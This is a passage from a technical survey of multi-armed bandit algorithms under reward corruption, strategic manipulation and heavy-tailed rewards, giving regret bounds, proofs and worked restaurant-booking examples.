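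The widened interval, by contrast, still works. Wang and colleagues assume that clean rewards lie in [0, 1] and limit alterations only by their total, so one alteration may use the whole budget. If the learner knows C, elimination with widened intervals has regret of order

Σᵢ log T / Δᵢ + KC.

No algorithm can avoid the factor K against the strong attacker. Suppose that one of K arms always pays 1 and the rest pay 0. The strong attacker changes the reward to 0 only when the learner pulls the good arm, so he can hide it for C pulls of that arm. After about KC/2 rounds, at least half of the arms have been pulled no more than C times. If the good arm is one of them, the learner has seen only zeros and has regret of order KC. A weak attacker would have to change the good arm's potential reward in every round, so he could hide it for only C rounds.

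Wang and colleagues first separate attacks from corruptions in the case where the learner knows C. In that case, a strong attacker can cause about K times as much regret as a weak one with the same budget.

Bogunovic and colleagues obtained related results for linear bandits in 2021 with an algorithm called Robust Phased Elimination. Di and Gu report that its regret for a known C is of order √(dT log K) + d^(3/2)·C up to logarithmic factors, where d is the number of features. The same work proves a lower bound of order dC that holds even for d orthogonal arms. This case is equivalent to an ordinary bandit with d arms, so the lower bound agrees with the KC bound above.

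### What changes when the learner doesn't know C

The separation also holds when C is unknown. BARBAR guarantees regret of a polylogarithmic term plus KC against weak attackers, but Wang and colleagues show that no algorithm can guarantee a polylogarithmic term plus any fixed power of C against strong attackers.

The argument relies on a general fact about attacks. If a learner's regret without tampering is R, a strong attacker can cause linear regret with a budget of order R by making the target look best, as described earlier. A learner whose regret without tampering is of order log² T can therefore be forced into linear regret with a budget of order log² T. A bound of the excluded form would still be polylogarithmic at that budget, so the learner cannot satisfy it.

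The same fact implies that if a learner's regret is at most of order T^a + C^b, this bound must be at least linear in T when C is of order T^a, so b must be at least 1/a. If the learner's regret without corruption is of order √T, the corruption term in such a bound must therefore be at least of order C².

Wang and colleagues reach that limit with an algorithm that works in phases, each twice as long as the last. The learner starts with a corruption allowance of √T/K and later halves it from phase to phase. With two arms and a million rounds, the allowance is 500 in the early phases and 16 in a later phase of 32,768 rounds.

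Suppose that the true C is 20, just above that allowance. The algorithm may now drop the best arm, but with high probability only in favour of one whose mean is at most 2KC/L lower, where L is the length of the phase. This comes to about 0.0024, so the noodle bar, with its lead of 0.1, is safe in that phase. In general, about C·L rounds remain at this point, and a loss of order KC/L in each of them adds up to order KC². Up to logarithmic factors, the total regret is of order

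√(KT) + KC².

This bound is additive. Wang and colleagues also prove multiplicative bounds, in which C multiplies a power of T. When C is known, a variant of elimination that stops dropping arms after a set number of pulls has regret of order √(KT(log T + C)). When C is unknown, they run about log₂ T copies of this variant, each assuming a different budget, and a second algorithm learns which copy performs best. Regret is then of order √(KC)·T^(2/3) or KC√T, depending on the second algorithm, up to logarithmic factors.

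*Robust Thompson Sampling Algorithms Against Reward Poisoning Attacks* takes a simpler approach. For an arm with n pulls, the learner draws a value from a normal distribution with variance 1/(n + 1), as in ordinary Thompson sampling with normal distributions, but raises its centre by B/(n + 1), where B is the corruption it allows for. Tampering can lower the centre by at most C/(n + 1), so the allowance fully offsets it whenever B is at least C. The proof assumes that clean rewards lie in [0, 1] and limits only the total alteration. Expected regret is then of order

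√(KT log K) + KB.

A learner who knows C sets B = C. If C is unknown, the paper suggests B = √(T ln K / K), which is about 589 for two arms and a million rounds. This keeps regret at order √(KT log K) for every C up to B, but gives no useful guarantee when C exceeds B.

The more elaborate methods for an unknown C have no better bounds than such a fixed guess. For C up to about √(T/K), the guess gives regret of order √(KT), while the phased algorithm's bound adds KC². For larger C, KC² exceeds T, so neither bound is useful. With the larger guess B = T^(2/3)/K, regret is of order T^(2/3) for every C up to B, which is no worse than the √(KC)·T^(2/3) bound. This comparison ignores logarithmic factors and covers only upper bounds, so the phased algorithm may still do better in practice when there is little tampering.

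### When rare choices carry a large weight

Di and Gu study a harder problem, the adversarial linear bandit, in which the vector that determines the rewards can change from round to round. Algorithms for such problems usually divide each observed reward by the probability of choosing that action. If the learner chooses an action with probability 0.1%, it multiplies the reward by 1,000 in rounds when it chooses that action and records 0 in the others. This makes the estimate correct on average, even though the learner rarely tries the action.

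This weighting also magnifies the effect of tampering. A strong attacker can wait until the learner draws the rare action and then change the reward by 1, which shifts the estimate by 1,000. Ten such changes shift the action's cumulative estimate by 10,000 but use only 10 units of the corruption budget. A weak attacker must choose the change before the draw, so it takes effect with probability 0.1%, and each unit shifts the estimate by 1 on average.

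Di and Gu's algorithm assigns each action a radius, a number of at least 1 that never decreases. It constructs the estimates so that a change of c in the observed reward shifts the estimate for any action by at most 3c times that action's radius, whichever action the learner has drawn. A rarely chosen action can still have a large radius, but because radii never decrease, the total shift in an action's estimate over all rounds is at most 3C times its final radius. The learner offsets this error by giving each action a bonus proportional to its radius when setting the probabilities for the next draw.

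For K actions with d features, regret is of order √(dT log K) + dC with high probability, up to logarithmic factors. The dC term matches the lower bound from Bogunovic and colleagues, and the first term matches the best known rate without corruption. The learner must know C. The theorem assumes that clean observations lie between −2 and 2 and that no alteration exceeds 1. Clipping can replace the second condition, but it makes the constants larger.

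The algorithm also handles infinitely many actions if the learner first replaces them with a fine grid. Regret is then of order d√T + dC. The first term in the best earlier bound, by Liu and colleagues in 2024, was larger by a factor of √d. But the number of grid points grows exponentially with d, and Di and Gu leave open whether an efficient algorithm can achieve the same rate.

### Why a budget of order log T defeats UCB but not these algorithms

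In the restaurant example, erasing 75 bookings was enough to mislead UCB for a million rounds, because UCB rarely shows a restaurant that looks bad. Other algorithms can withstand much larger corruption budgets because they collect more data on arms that look bad.

By comparison, elimination with widened intervals and an allowance of C = 500 drops an arm only when its average is behind the leader's by more than 2C/n plus twice the clean width. If the attacker records a 0 for every noodle bar visit, the pizzeria leads by 0.5, so the noodle bar is not dropped for at least 2,000 pulls. By then the attacker has had to erase about 1,200 bookings, more than twice his budget.

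Larger false values don't help him, because a total reduction of 500 puts the noodle bar's average about 500/n − 0.1 below the pizzeria's, and that is always less than the required gap of 1,000/n.

Even if nobody tampers, the site loses about 1,560 more bookings with this protection when δ = 5%, because it shows the pizzeria about 22,900 times before dropping it, compared with 7,300 times without the allowance. Some loss of this kind is inevitable against strong attackers, who can defeat any learner with a budget of the order of that learner's clean regret. A learner that withstands a budget C must therefore have clean regret of at least order C.

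BARBAR avoids this trade-off because it faces only weak attackers, who cannot predict its random choices. So to make the noodle bar look bad throughout an epoch, they have to alter its potential reward in nearly every round.

The table gives regret up to constants and logarithmic factors. For the weak-attacker results, clipping can replace the limit on altered rewards.

| Algorithm | Attacker | Range assumed | Regret |
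|---|---|---|---|
| Layered elimination, Lykouris and colleagues | Weak, C unknown | Clean and altered rewards in [0, 1] | (KC + 1) · Σᵢ 1/Δᵢ |
| BARBAR, Gupta and colleagues | Weak, C unknown | Clean and altered rewards in [0, 1] | KC + Σᵢ 1/Δᵢ |
| Elimination with widened intervals, Wang and colleagues | Strong, C known | Clean rewards in [0, 1], altered rewards unrestricted | KC + Σᵢ 1/Δᵢ |
| Phased elimination, Wang and colleagues | Strong, C unknown | Clean rewards in [0, 1], altered rewards unrestricted | √(KT) + KC² |
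| Selection among assumed budgets, Wang and colleagues | Strong, C unknown | Clean rewards in [0, 1], altered rewards unrestricted | √(KC) · T^(2/3) or KC√T |
| Robust Thompson sampling | Strong, C known | Clean rewards in [0, 1], altered rewards unrestricted | √(KT) + KC |
| Robust Thompson sampling with a fixed allowance | Strong, C unknown but at most √(T ln K / K) | Clean rewards in [0, 1], altered rewards unrestricted | √(KT) |
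| Radius-based algorithm for adversarial linear bandits, Di and Gu | Strong, C known | Clean observations in [−2, 2], each alteration at most 1 or clipped | √(dT log K) + dC |

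## Which guarantees hold however large the altered rewards are?

A single large reduction of the best arm's reward can make UCB favor a worse arm for a million rounds or more. If nobody can lower the best arm's rewards, the size of any one alteration matters much less, although regret still grows with the total amount of manipulation. If the learner can pay to see true rewards and relies only on those, neither the size of each alteration nor the total amount matters.

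### Arms that inflate their own rewards

Restaurants may offer discounts or free dishes to get better reviews. In *The Intrinsic Robustness of Stochastic Bandits to Strategic Manipulation*, Feng, Parkes and Xu (2019) treat each arm as a player who wants the learner to choose it as often as possible. Arm i can change its own rewards by at most a budget of Bᵢ in total, but cannot change those of other arms. Clean rewards are sub-Gaussian, and altered rewards may take any value. The model gives the best arm a budget of zero, since inflating its rewards would only help the learner.

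For UCB with the width 3σ√(ln T / n), expected regret is at most

Σᵢ [max{3Bᵢ, 81σ² ln T / Δᵢ} + 1 + 3Δᵢ],

where the sum runs over the inferior arms. Only the total Bᵢ appears in the bound, so one alteration of 900 counts the same as 900 alterations of 1.

The proof adapts the usual one for UCB. Once an inferior arm has been pulled max{81σ² ln T / Δᵢ², 3Bᵢ/Δᵢ} times, its confidence width is at most Δᵢ/3, and manipulation adds at most Δᵢ/3 to its average. UCB can then choose the arm again only if chance has made its unmanipulated average unusually high or the best arm's average unusually low, which adds about two pulls in expectation. This argument requires that nobody has lowered the best arm's rewards.

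Inflating an arm's rewards also corrects itself, as lucky early rewards do, because it leads to more pulls of that arm. In the restaurant example with σ = 1/2 and a million rounds, the site loses about 100,000 bookings if the noodle bar's first reward is lowered by 5.7, but about 11 if the pizzeria's first reward is raised by 5.7. The table shows the approximate loss when the pizzeria adds its whole budget to its first reward, assuming that clean averages equal their means.

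| Pizzeria's budget | Bookings lost | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 280 | 2,800 |
| 930 | 1,530 | 2,800 |
| 5,000 | 6,000 | 15,000 |
| 100,000 | 90,000 | 300,000 |

A budget below about 930 does not change the bound, but the loss can still grow, because the bound is about ten times the loss without manipulation. The last row shows the limit of the guarantee: when the budget is of the same order as T, even protecting the best arm cannot prevent linear regret.

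Feng and colleagues prove similar bounds for epsilon-greedy and Thompson sampling. For each arm, the epsilon-greedy bound has 3Bᵢ plus a term of order ln T / Δᵢ, and the Thompson sampling bound has 6Bᵢ in place of 3Bᵢ. All three bounds also cover a single attacker who controls every inferior arm and may lower rewards as well as raise them. Unlike BARBAR's guarantee, they do not multiply the total budget by the number of arms.

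### Why an arm spends its budget at once

Against UCB, an arm's dominant strategy is to add its entire budget to its reward the first time the learner chooses it. This gets the arm the most pulls whatever the other arms do. Waiting might seem better, because early pulls shrink the arm's confidence width and dilute its false reward while its competitors still have wide intervals.

The proof compares two runs in which every arm has the same list of clean rewards. In one run the pizzeria uses its whole budget at once, and in the other it follows a different plan. The other arms react only to their own histories, so whenever the pizzeria has the same number of pulls in both runs, the other arms' records are also identical. The pizzeria's index is at least as high in the lump-sum run, because its average already includes the whole budget. If UCB chooses the pizzeria next in the other run, it also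 chooses it in the lump-sum run, so the pizzeria never has fewer pulls under the lump-sum plan.

If every inferior arm follows this strategy, regret grows at least linearly with the budgets. With two arms, regret is at least B/2 minus a term of order ln T / Δ. The same lower bound holds for epsilon-greedy and Thompson sampling when arms spend their budgets at once, but Feng and colleagues could not determine whether this strategy is an equilibrium against those algorithms. In their simulations with three arms and 10,000 rounds, regret rose roughly in proportion to the total budget for all three algorithms. Giving the best arm a budget too made little difference.

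When rewards cannot exceed 1, the best strategy is to raise each reward to 1 until the budget runs out. The pizzeria would turn about half its visits into fake bookings, so a budget of 930 would last about 1,860 visits. By then, it would have inflated its record by the same total as if it had used the whole budget at once, and the site would lose almost as much. The difference in regret is at most of order Δ ln T / (1 − μ*)², where Δ is the smallest gap and μ* is the best arm's mean. A bounded range makes it much harder to suppress the noodle bar but barely limits the harm from promoting the pizzeria.

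### Choosing several arms at once

A crowdsourcing platform may assign a task to several workers, each of whom can make their work look better than it is. *Combinatorial Bandits under Strategic Manipulations* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2021) studies learners that choose a set of arms in each round and see a reward from each arm in the set. The paper assumes that a set's expected reward does not fall when an arm's mean rises, and that small changes in the means have a limited effect on that expected reward. Its algorithm, SCUCB, adds B_max/n to each arm's usual index, where n is the number of times the arm has been chosen and B_max is the largest manipulation budget of any arm. With m arms and fixed gaps, SCUCB's regret over T rounds is of order m log T + m·B_max.

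SCUCB requires B_max as an input. Dong and colleagues present this as a weaker requirement than that of Feng and colleagues, whose learner they say has access to how much of its budget each arm has spent. They seem to have misread Feng and colleagues, who write the spent budget as a separate term in the index, but adding that term to the clean average gives the average observed reward, which ordinary UCB already uses.

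The extra term can lower or raise the loss, depending on the number of rounds. Suppose the pizzeria adds 930 to its first reward, and the learner adds 930/n to both restaurants' indices. Over 5,000 rounds, the extra term lowers the loss from about 440 bookings to 310, because the noodle bar gets a bonus too and the site keeps trying it. Over a million rounds, it raises the loss from about 1,530 to 2,600, because the pizzeria's bonus takes longer to fade. This may explain why SCUCB did well in the synthetic experiments by Dong and colleagues, which lasted 5,000 rounds. With two arms chosen per round and B_max between 70 and 130, its regret was 8% to 31% lower than ordinary combinatorial UCB's.

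### When the best arm is really protected

Feng and colleagues note that their bound still holds if someone can raise the best arm's rewards but not lower them. Some sites pay users to try unfamiliar options, and these users tend to rate them too highly. This bias meets the condition even if it affects every arm, provided its total stays small compared with T.

Restaurant reviews fit less well, because an owner who can buy praise for his own restaurant can usually also buy complaints about a competitor's. The noodle bar is then exposed to the attacks described earlier, which need little manipulation. The platform would have to ensure that only a restaurant's own customers can rate it, with very few exceptions.

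The condition also depends on the arms' incentives. Suppose the site earns a commission on the bills that restaurants report, and each restaurant keeps whatever it does not report. The noodle bar then has a reason to underreport its rewards. *Strategic Multi-Armed Bandit Problems Under Debt-Free Reporting* (2025) describes an earlier result that when arms can keep part of their rewards and the learner runs an ordinary low-regret algorithm, the arms can reach an equilibrium that leaves the learner with only sublinear total revenue. *Strategic Arms with Side Communication Prevail Over Low-Regret MAB Algorithms* (2024) constructs an approximate equilibrium of this kind for arms that communicate. In it, the learner pulls all arms about equally often and earns little, whichever low-regret algorithm it uses.

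### Learning only from verified rewards

A site can check some of its data instead of protecting one arm. Rangi and colleagues let the learner decide in each round whether to pay for a verified reward, which the attacker cannot alter. For example, the site might confirm a booking against payment records. Phoning the restaurant would not be enough if the restaurant were inflating the figures.

Their simplest algorithm, Secure-ETC, explores first and then commits to one arm. It verifies every reward during exploration and ignores all rewards afterwards, so false rewards never enter its estimates. It decides when to stop exploring by using best-arm identification with fixed confidence, which *Optimal Best Arm Identification with Fixed Confidence* (2016) defines as the task of naming the best arm with an error probability of at most δ, using as few samples as possible on average.

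Secure-ETC sets its error probability δ to 1/T. A wrong choice can add up to ΔᵢT to the regret, so at this probability it adds at most the largest gap to the expected regret. The algorithm needs on the order of Σᵢ log T / Δᵢ² verifications, and its regret is of order Σᵢ log T / Δᵢ, the same as for UCB without an attack. Both bounds hold even if an attacker alters every unverified reward by any amount.

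A simple version for two restaurants alternates between them until their verified averages differ by at least σ√(8 ln T / n), where n is the number of visits to each. With the usual gap of 0.1, σ = 1/2 and a million rounds, this takes about 2,760 visits to each restaurant. The site verifies about 5,500 rewards, or 0.6% of the total, and loses about 280 bookings.

Secure-ETC has a small chance of exploring until the last round, so Rangi and colleagues also propose Secure-UCB. It calculates each arm's index from that arm's N verified rewards, using a confidence width of √(400 log T / N). When it chooses an arm, it verifies the reward as long as N is at most 1200 log T divided by the square of a cautious estimate of the smallest gap. With high probability, only the best arm ever passes this threshold. After that, Secure-UCB ignores that arm's rewards, so the indices stop changing and it keeps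 choosing the same arm.

Secure-UCB and Secure-ETC have the same orders of regret and verification, but Secure-UCB's constants are much larger. In the restaurant example, the threshold is about 1.66 million, so Secure-UCB would verify the reward in all one million rounds, and Secure-ETC is clearly the better choice. The theorem does not cover this example because it requires T to be larger than a multiple of log T / Δ².

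### How few verifications can suffice

The number of verifications must grow roughly as fast as log T to keep regret at order log T. To prove this, Rangi and colleagues consider an attacker who reports 0 in every unverified round, whichever arm the learner chooses, so only verified rewards contain information about the arms. A bound from *On the Complexity of Best Arm Identification in Multi-Armed Bandit Models* (2014) implies that the probability of choosing a wrong arm after N verifications is at least about exp(−DN), where D measures how much one reward reveals about which arm it came from.

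If N is only of order (log T)^(1−α), for some α between 0 and 1, this probability shrinks so slowly that regret eventually exceeds any fixed power of log T. For bookings with means of 0.6 and 0.5, D is about 0.02, so reducing the error probability to one in a million would take at least roughly 690 verifications, about an eighth as many as in the simple scheme above.

These results hold for fixed gaps. If the gap can be arbitrarily small and the attacker's budget is unlimited, a learner with at most M verifications has a worst-case regret of at least order T√(K/M). In the proof, one arm gives a reward of 1 with probability slightly above one half, and all others do so with probability exactly one half. The attacker replaces every unverified reward with a fair coin toss. The gap is ¼√(K/M), which is too small to detect reliably from M verified rewards. With two arms, a million rounds and 10,000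 verifications, the gap is 0.0035 and the expected regret is at least about 820.

Matching the usual worst-case regret of order √(KT) would therefore take a number of verifications proportional to T. This is consistent with the guarantee for Secure-ETC, because its logarithmic number of verifications contains the factor 1/Δ². If each verification counts as one unit of regret, the total of regret and verifications is at least of order T^(2/3) in the worst case. Rangi and colleagues leave open the lower bound for a limited M at a fixed gap.

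A limited number of verifications is more useful when the attacker has a limited budget C. With M verifications and K arms, Secure-BARBAR verifies the first M/K pulls of each arm, then runs BARBAR while keeping later estimates close to the verified averages. Against weak attackers, its regret over T rounds depends on the smaller of C and T/√M, ignoring logarithmic factors and the number of arms. With a million rounds and 10,000 verifications, T/√M is 10,000, so verification improves the bound only when C exceeds roughly 10,000. The proof also includes a term of up to M for the verified pulls, which the theorem omits.

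The theorem assumes all rewards lie in [0, 1]. However, the part of the proof that gives the T/√M bound uses only the verified averages and the limit on how far estimates can move from them. That bound should therefore hold for altered rewards of any size, even against strong attackers, although Rangi and colleagues do not claim this. For strong attackers, they sketch a method that achieves the smaller of C and T/√M, up to logarithmic factors, but it requires C as an input.

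Later work extends verification to other settings. *Communication-Corruption Coupling and Verification in Cooperative Multi-Objective Bandits* (2026) gives several cooperating learners a shared limit on verifications. The attacker may know which rewards they will verify, and all unverified rewards are clipped to [0, 1]. *Gaussian Process Bandits for AI System Optimization with Selectively Verified Feedback* (2026) studies a learner with a strict limit on audits and a finite set of candidate models. If the number of audits grows like log T, the part of the regret bound due to wrong choices after the audits stays below a constant.

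### Verification when clean rewards have heavy tails

Verification removes false rewards but doesn't reduce the natural spread of the genuine ones. Rangi and colleagues prove their results only for rewards in [0, 1], so any conclusion from them about heavy-tailed rewards is an inference.

A learner might have to choose between a café that always earns 0.05 per visit and a wedding venue that usually earns nothing. The venue may never earn anything, or it may occasionally earn a large sum and average 0.1 per visit. The learner cannot tell these cases apart until it has verified one of the large payments. Reducing the chance of missing every payment to one in a million takes about 1,400 verified visits if the venue earns 10 with probability 1%, and about 13,800 if it earns 100 with probability 0.1%.

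A weaker moment assumption allows the same mean to come from larger, rarer rewards. If E[|X|^(1+ε)] is at most 1, a mean of Δ can come entirely from rewards of Δ^(−1/ε) that occur with probability Δ^((1+ε)/ε). In such cases, the number of verifications must therefore grow at least as fast as log T / Δ^((1+ε)/ε). This bound has order log T / Δ² for ε = 1 and log T / Δ³ for ε = 1/2.

Secure-ETC could still work if it used an identification method designed for heavy tails. *Optimal δ-Correct Best-Arm Selection for Heavy-Tailed Distributions* (2019) provides one for rewards that satisfy this kind of moment restriction, and its sample size matches the lower bound as δ approaches zero. The learner would need more verified rewards, but the attacker still couldn't influence how many.

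Protecting the best arm from manipulation helps ordinary UCB less when tails are heavy, because a genuine reward can be low enough to pull the arm's sample average far below its true mean, just as an altered reward could.

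## What do heavy tails cost a learner when nobody tampers?

If rewards have finite variance, a learner can keep its regret at the same order as for sub-Gaussian rewards by replacing the plain average with a more robust estimate. It needs many more pulls to tell two close arms apart when the variance is infinite. A learner that doesn't know how heavy the tails are has even higher regret, unless the best arm's rewards meet some further condition.

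### Why the plain average fails

Suppose the restaurant site counts the money each visit brings in. At one restaurant, ordinary parties spend about 26 euros on average, but one party in 100 is a wedding that spends 1,500, so the true mean is about 41. The site records nine visits of 20, 35, 25, 30, 15, 40, 25, 20 and 1,500 euros, which average 190. Nine visits include no wedding 91% of the time, and their average is then around 26, so a nine-visit average is hardly ever close to 41.

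Bubeck and colleagues bound the chance of such errors. If E[|X − μ|^(1+ε)] is at most v, then after n rewards

P(average − μ > η) ≤ 3v / (n^ε η^(1+ε)).

For ε = 1 this is Chebyshev's inequality with an extra factor of 3. The probability falls only as a power of n, whereas for sub-Gaussian rewards it falls exponentially.

Chebyshev's bound on the error of the sample average can't be improved much in general, because some distributions come close to it. Suppose a reward is 2,000 with probability 1 in 4 million and 0 otherwise, so that E[X²] = 1. In 1,000 pulls, the chance of at least one nonzero reward is about 1 in 4,000, and a single one raises the average to 2, although the true mean is 0.0005. Chebyshev's inequality limits the chance of an error above 1 to 1 in 1,000. For normally distributed rewards with a variance of 1, the chance is below 10⁻²¹⁷.

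UCB is especially sensitive to heavy tails because its confidence widths must hold with very high probability. If the permitted error probability in round t is 1/t², the Chebyshev width after n pulls is σt/√n. Since n can't exceed t, this width is always at least σ√t, so it never shrinks below the gap between the arms' mean rewards and the learner never stops exploring.

### Three better estimators

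The truncated mean counts a reward as 0 if its absolute value exceeds a cut-off. Bubeck and colleagues set the cut-off for the t-th reward at (ut / log(1/δ))^(1/(1+ε)), where u bounds the raw moment E[|X|^(1+ε)] and δ is the permitted error probability. In the example, with ε = 1 and δ = 5%, the cut-off rises from 88 euros at the first visit to 264 euros at the ninth, so the wedding counts as 0 and the estimate is 23 euros. From about the 290th visit, the cut-off is above 1,500 euros and weddings count in full.

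Cutting off rewards at B changes the mean by at most u/B^ε. The remaining rewards lie between −B and B, and their random error includes a term of order B log(1/δ)/n. Raising B reduces the error from the cut-off but increases this term, and the formula above makes the two about equal.

Median-of-means divides the rewards into blocks, averages each block and takes the median of these averages. With three blocks of three visits, the averages are 26.7, 28.3 and 515. The estimate is their median, 28.3, which the wedding doesn't distort because it falls in only one block.

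Catoni's estimator is the value m that solves

Σᵢ ψ(a(Xᵢ − m)) = 0,

where ψ is an increasing function that grows only logarithmically for large values. With ψ(x) = x, the solution would be the plain average. The factor a shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n, so the estimator discounts large rewards less as data accumulate. The guarantee requires a finite variance.

For all three, the error is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most of order

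v^(1/(1+ε)) · (log(1/δ)/n)^(ε/(1+ε)),

with u in place of v for the truncated mean and only ε = 1 for Catoni's estimator. For median-of-means with k blocks of N = n/k rewards each, the proof takes three steps:

- By the bound for the plain average, a single block's average exceeds μ + η with probability at most 3v/(N^ε η^(1+ε)). Choosing η = (12v)^(1/(1+ε)) · N^(−ε/(1+ε)) makes this 1/4.
- The median exceeds μ + η only if at least half of the blocks do. The blocks are independent, so by Hoeffding's inequality this has a probability of at most exp(−2k(1/4)²) = exp(−k/8).
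- With k = 8 ln(1/δ), this probability equals δ. Substituting N = n/k gives η = (12v)^(1/(1+ε)) · (8 ln(1/δ)/n)^(ε/(1+ε)).

Rounding to whole blocks adds a constant factor, and the same argument covers errors in the other direction.

The table gives the proven one-sided widths after 1,000 rewards with E[X²] at most 1. The last column assumes sub-Gaussian rewards with σ = 1.

| Permitted error probability | Plain average | Truncated mean | Median-of-means | Catoni | Plain average, sub-Gaussian |
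|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.14 | 0.22 | 0.77 | 0.11 | 0.08 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 32 | 0.47 | 1.64 | 0.24 | 0.17 |
| 10⁻¹² | 31,600 | 0.66 | 2.31 | 0.33 | 0.24 |

At the 5% level, the plain average has a narrower guaranteed confidence interval than two of the robust estimators. It becomes useless only at the confidence levels that UCB needs in later rounds.

When the variance is infinite, no estimator can do better than the exponent ε/(1+ε), according to a matching lower bound in the survey *Mean estimation and regression under heavy-tailed distributions* (2019). *Information Lower Bounds for Robust Mean Estimation* (2024) likewise reports that no estimator achieves sub-Gaussian widths in this case. With a finite variance, even an estimator that doesn't know the variance can come very close to the sub-Gaussian width, according to *Optimality in Mean Estimation* (2023). But UCB also has to calculate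 the width, which depends on the variance.

### Regret with known moments

Robust UCB, the algorithm of Bubeck and colleagues, adds the matching width to one of these estimates and picks the arm with the largest sum. The proof is the same as for ordinary UCB, with the new width in place of the old one. With the truncated mean, regret over T rounds is at most

Σᵢ [8 (4u/Δᵢ)^(1/ε) log T + 5Δᵢ].

For ε = 1, each arm contributes regret of order log T / Δᵢ, as with sub-Gaussian rewards. Even bounded rewards would not improve this order in general. For smaller ε, regret still grows logarithmically with T, but its dependence on the gap worsens to Δᵢ^(−1/ε).

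This dependence is unavoidable. In the lower-bound proof, both arms usually return 0 and occasionally return a large reward, and the better arm does so twice as often. As with the wedding venue earlier, a smaller ε allows these rewards to be larger and rarer. The table applies this construction to means of 0.2 and 0.1, with u = 1 and a million rounds. The last column shows roughly how many times a learner with low regret on all such problems must pull the worse arm. It is log T divided by the information from one pull of that arm.

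| ε | Size of payment | Probability, better arm | Probability, worse arm | Pulls of the worse arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 4% | 2% | 2,200 |
| 1/2 | 25 | 0.8% | 0.4% | 11,200 |
| 1/4 | 625 | 0.032% | 0.016% | 281,000 |

The upper bound has much larger constants. For ε = 1/2 and a gap of 0.1, it allows a regret of about 177,000 in a million rounds, which is more than the 100,000 from always choosing the worse arm. It becomes informative after about 1.8 million rounds.

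If the gaps may be arbitrarily small, the worst-case regret is of order

u^(1/(1+ε)) · K^(ε/(1+ε)) · T^(1/(1+ε)).

The lower-bound argument makes the gap Δ too small to detect. Ruling out one arm takes on the order of Δ^(−(1+ε)/ε) pulls for u = 1, so with K arms and T rounds the learner can't reliably find the best arm if Δ is about (K/T)^(ε/(1+ε)). Losing Δ in most rounds gives the rate above. Robust UCB matches this rate up to a logarithmic factor. The rate is √(KT) when the variance is finite (ε = 1) and approaches T as ε approaches 0.

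### What the learner has to know

With the truncated mean, the learner needs ε and u for both the cut-off and the width. Catoni's estimator needs a bound on the variance. Median-of-means needs no moment bound to compute the estimate, which Bubeck and colleagues count as an advantage, but Robust UCB still needs ε and v to calculate the width. Median-of-means and Catoni's estimator work the same way if every reward shifts by a constant, whereas the truncated mean depends on where zero lies. The truncated mean needs the fewest computing resources to update, while Catoni's estimator requires storing every reward.

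The moment bound limits how much of an arm's mean can come from rewards too rare to have appeared yet. If E[X²] is at most 1, rewards with a combined probability below 1% can add at most 0.1 to the mean. Without such a bound, they could add any amount, so an arm with low observed rewards might still be the best one.

Genalti, Marsigli and colleagues (2023), in *(ε, u)-Adaptive Regret Minimization in Heavy-Tailed Bandits*, prove that not knowing ε or the moment bound u can increase a learner's regret. If two problems have the same ε but different moment bounds, u and a larger u′, then on at least one of them a learner that doesn't know the bound has regret above the usual worst-case rate by a factor of order (u′/u)^(ε/(1+ε)²). With a finite variance and bounds that differ by a factor of 10,000, this factor is 10. If u is known but ε is not, the regret can exceed the usual rate by a factor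 of order T^(1/16), or about 2.4 in a million rounds.

### A condition on the sign of the tails

A learner can avoid this price if the best arm's extreme rewards are mostly losses. Huang, Dai and Huang (2022), in *Adaptive Best-of-Both-Worlds Algorithm for Heavy-Tailed Multi-Armed Bandits*, introduced the condition for losses under the name truncated non-negativity. Genalti and colleagues restate it for rewards as truncated non-positivity. The best arm's reward X must satisfy

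E[X · 1{|X| > M}] ≤ 0 for every M ≥ 0,

where 1{|X| > M} equals 1 if |X| exceeds M and 0 otherwise. Whatever the cut-off, the rewards beyond it must therefore add up to zero or less on average.

The condition helps because truncation can then only make the best arm look better. Suppose a network is choosing a route, and the reward is minus the delay in milliseconds. The best route usually takes 10 ms, but one packet in 100 takes 1,000 ms, so its mean reward is −19.9. If the learner counts the long delays as 0, the estimate is about −9.9. UCB only needs to avoid underestimating the best arm, so the learner can leave the truncation error out of its width. The width then only has to cover random variation among rewards below the cut-off, which the learner can estimate from the data with the empirical Bernstein inequality described earlier.

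AdaR-UCB, the algorithm of Genalti and colleagues, pulls the chosen arm twice each time and stores the two rewards separately. It uses one set to choose a cut-off that at most about 5.8 ln(1/δ) of the rewards in that set exceed, and the other to calculate the truncated mean and its width. Its regret is at most

Σᵢ [(120 (u/Δᵢ)^(1/ε) + 24Δᵢ/P(Xᵢ ≠ 0)) log(T/2) + 20Δᵢ],

without knowing ε or u. The first term matches the order for known moments. The second arises because the algorithm needs enough non-zero rewards to set a cut-off, so it is large for an arm that rarely pays anything. Genalti and colleagues don't know whether this term is necessary. They also show that the condition doesn't make the underlying problem easier, since the worst-case lower bound for known moments has the same order with or without it.

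Huang and colleagues had already reached the best worst-case rate under the condition, even when the loss distributions change over time. *uniINF* (2024) also works without being given the tail parameters, in both fixed and changing environments, and relies on the same condition.

How restrictive the condition is depends on what the rewards measure. At M = 0, it requires the best arm's mean reward to be at most 0. Rewards defined as minus a delay or a cost always meet it, but bookings and revenue usually don't. Subtracting 1 from every reward is enough to meet it when rewards lie in [0, 1], but no constant is enough for revenue with a heavy upper tail, because the largest values still dominate beyond a high cut-off.

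Zhao, Ito and Li (2025), in *Heavy-tailed Linear Bandits*, call the condition hard to verify in practice. Their algorithm avoids it by adding a bonus that offsets the error from clipping large losses. An earlier algorithm by Cheng, Zhou and Ji also allows large losses of either sign, but the learner must know the order of the moment and the bound on it.

### The price of assuming nothing more

In 2025, Genalti and Metelli (2025), in *Open Problem*, asked how well a learner can do with unknown tail parameters. In July 2026, Genalti and Metelli (2026), in *Parameter-Free Heavy-Tailed Bandits*, settled the question for learners that make no further assumption. They prove a trade-off between two guarantees. The worst-case rate W(T) limits regret to u^(1/(1+ε)) · W(T) on every problem, whatever u is. The fixed-problem rate F(T) limits regret on any one problem to F(T) times the sum of the gaps,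 once T is large enough. If the learner knows ε but not u, and W(T) grows more slowly than T, then for large T

F(T) · W(T)^((1+ε)/ε) ≥ c · T^((1+ε)/ε),

where c depends only on ε.

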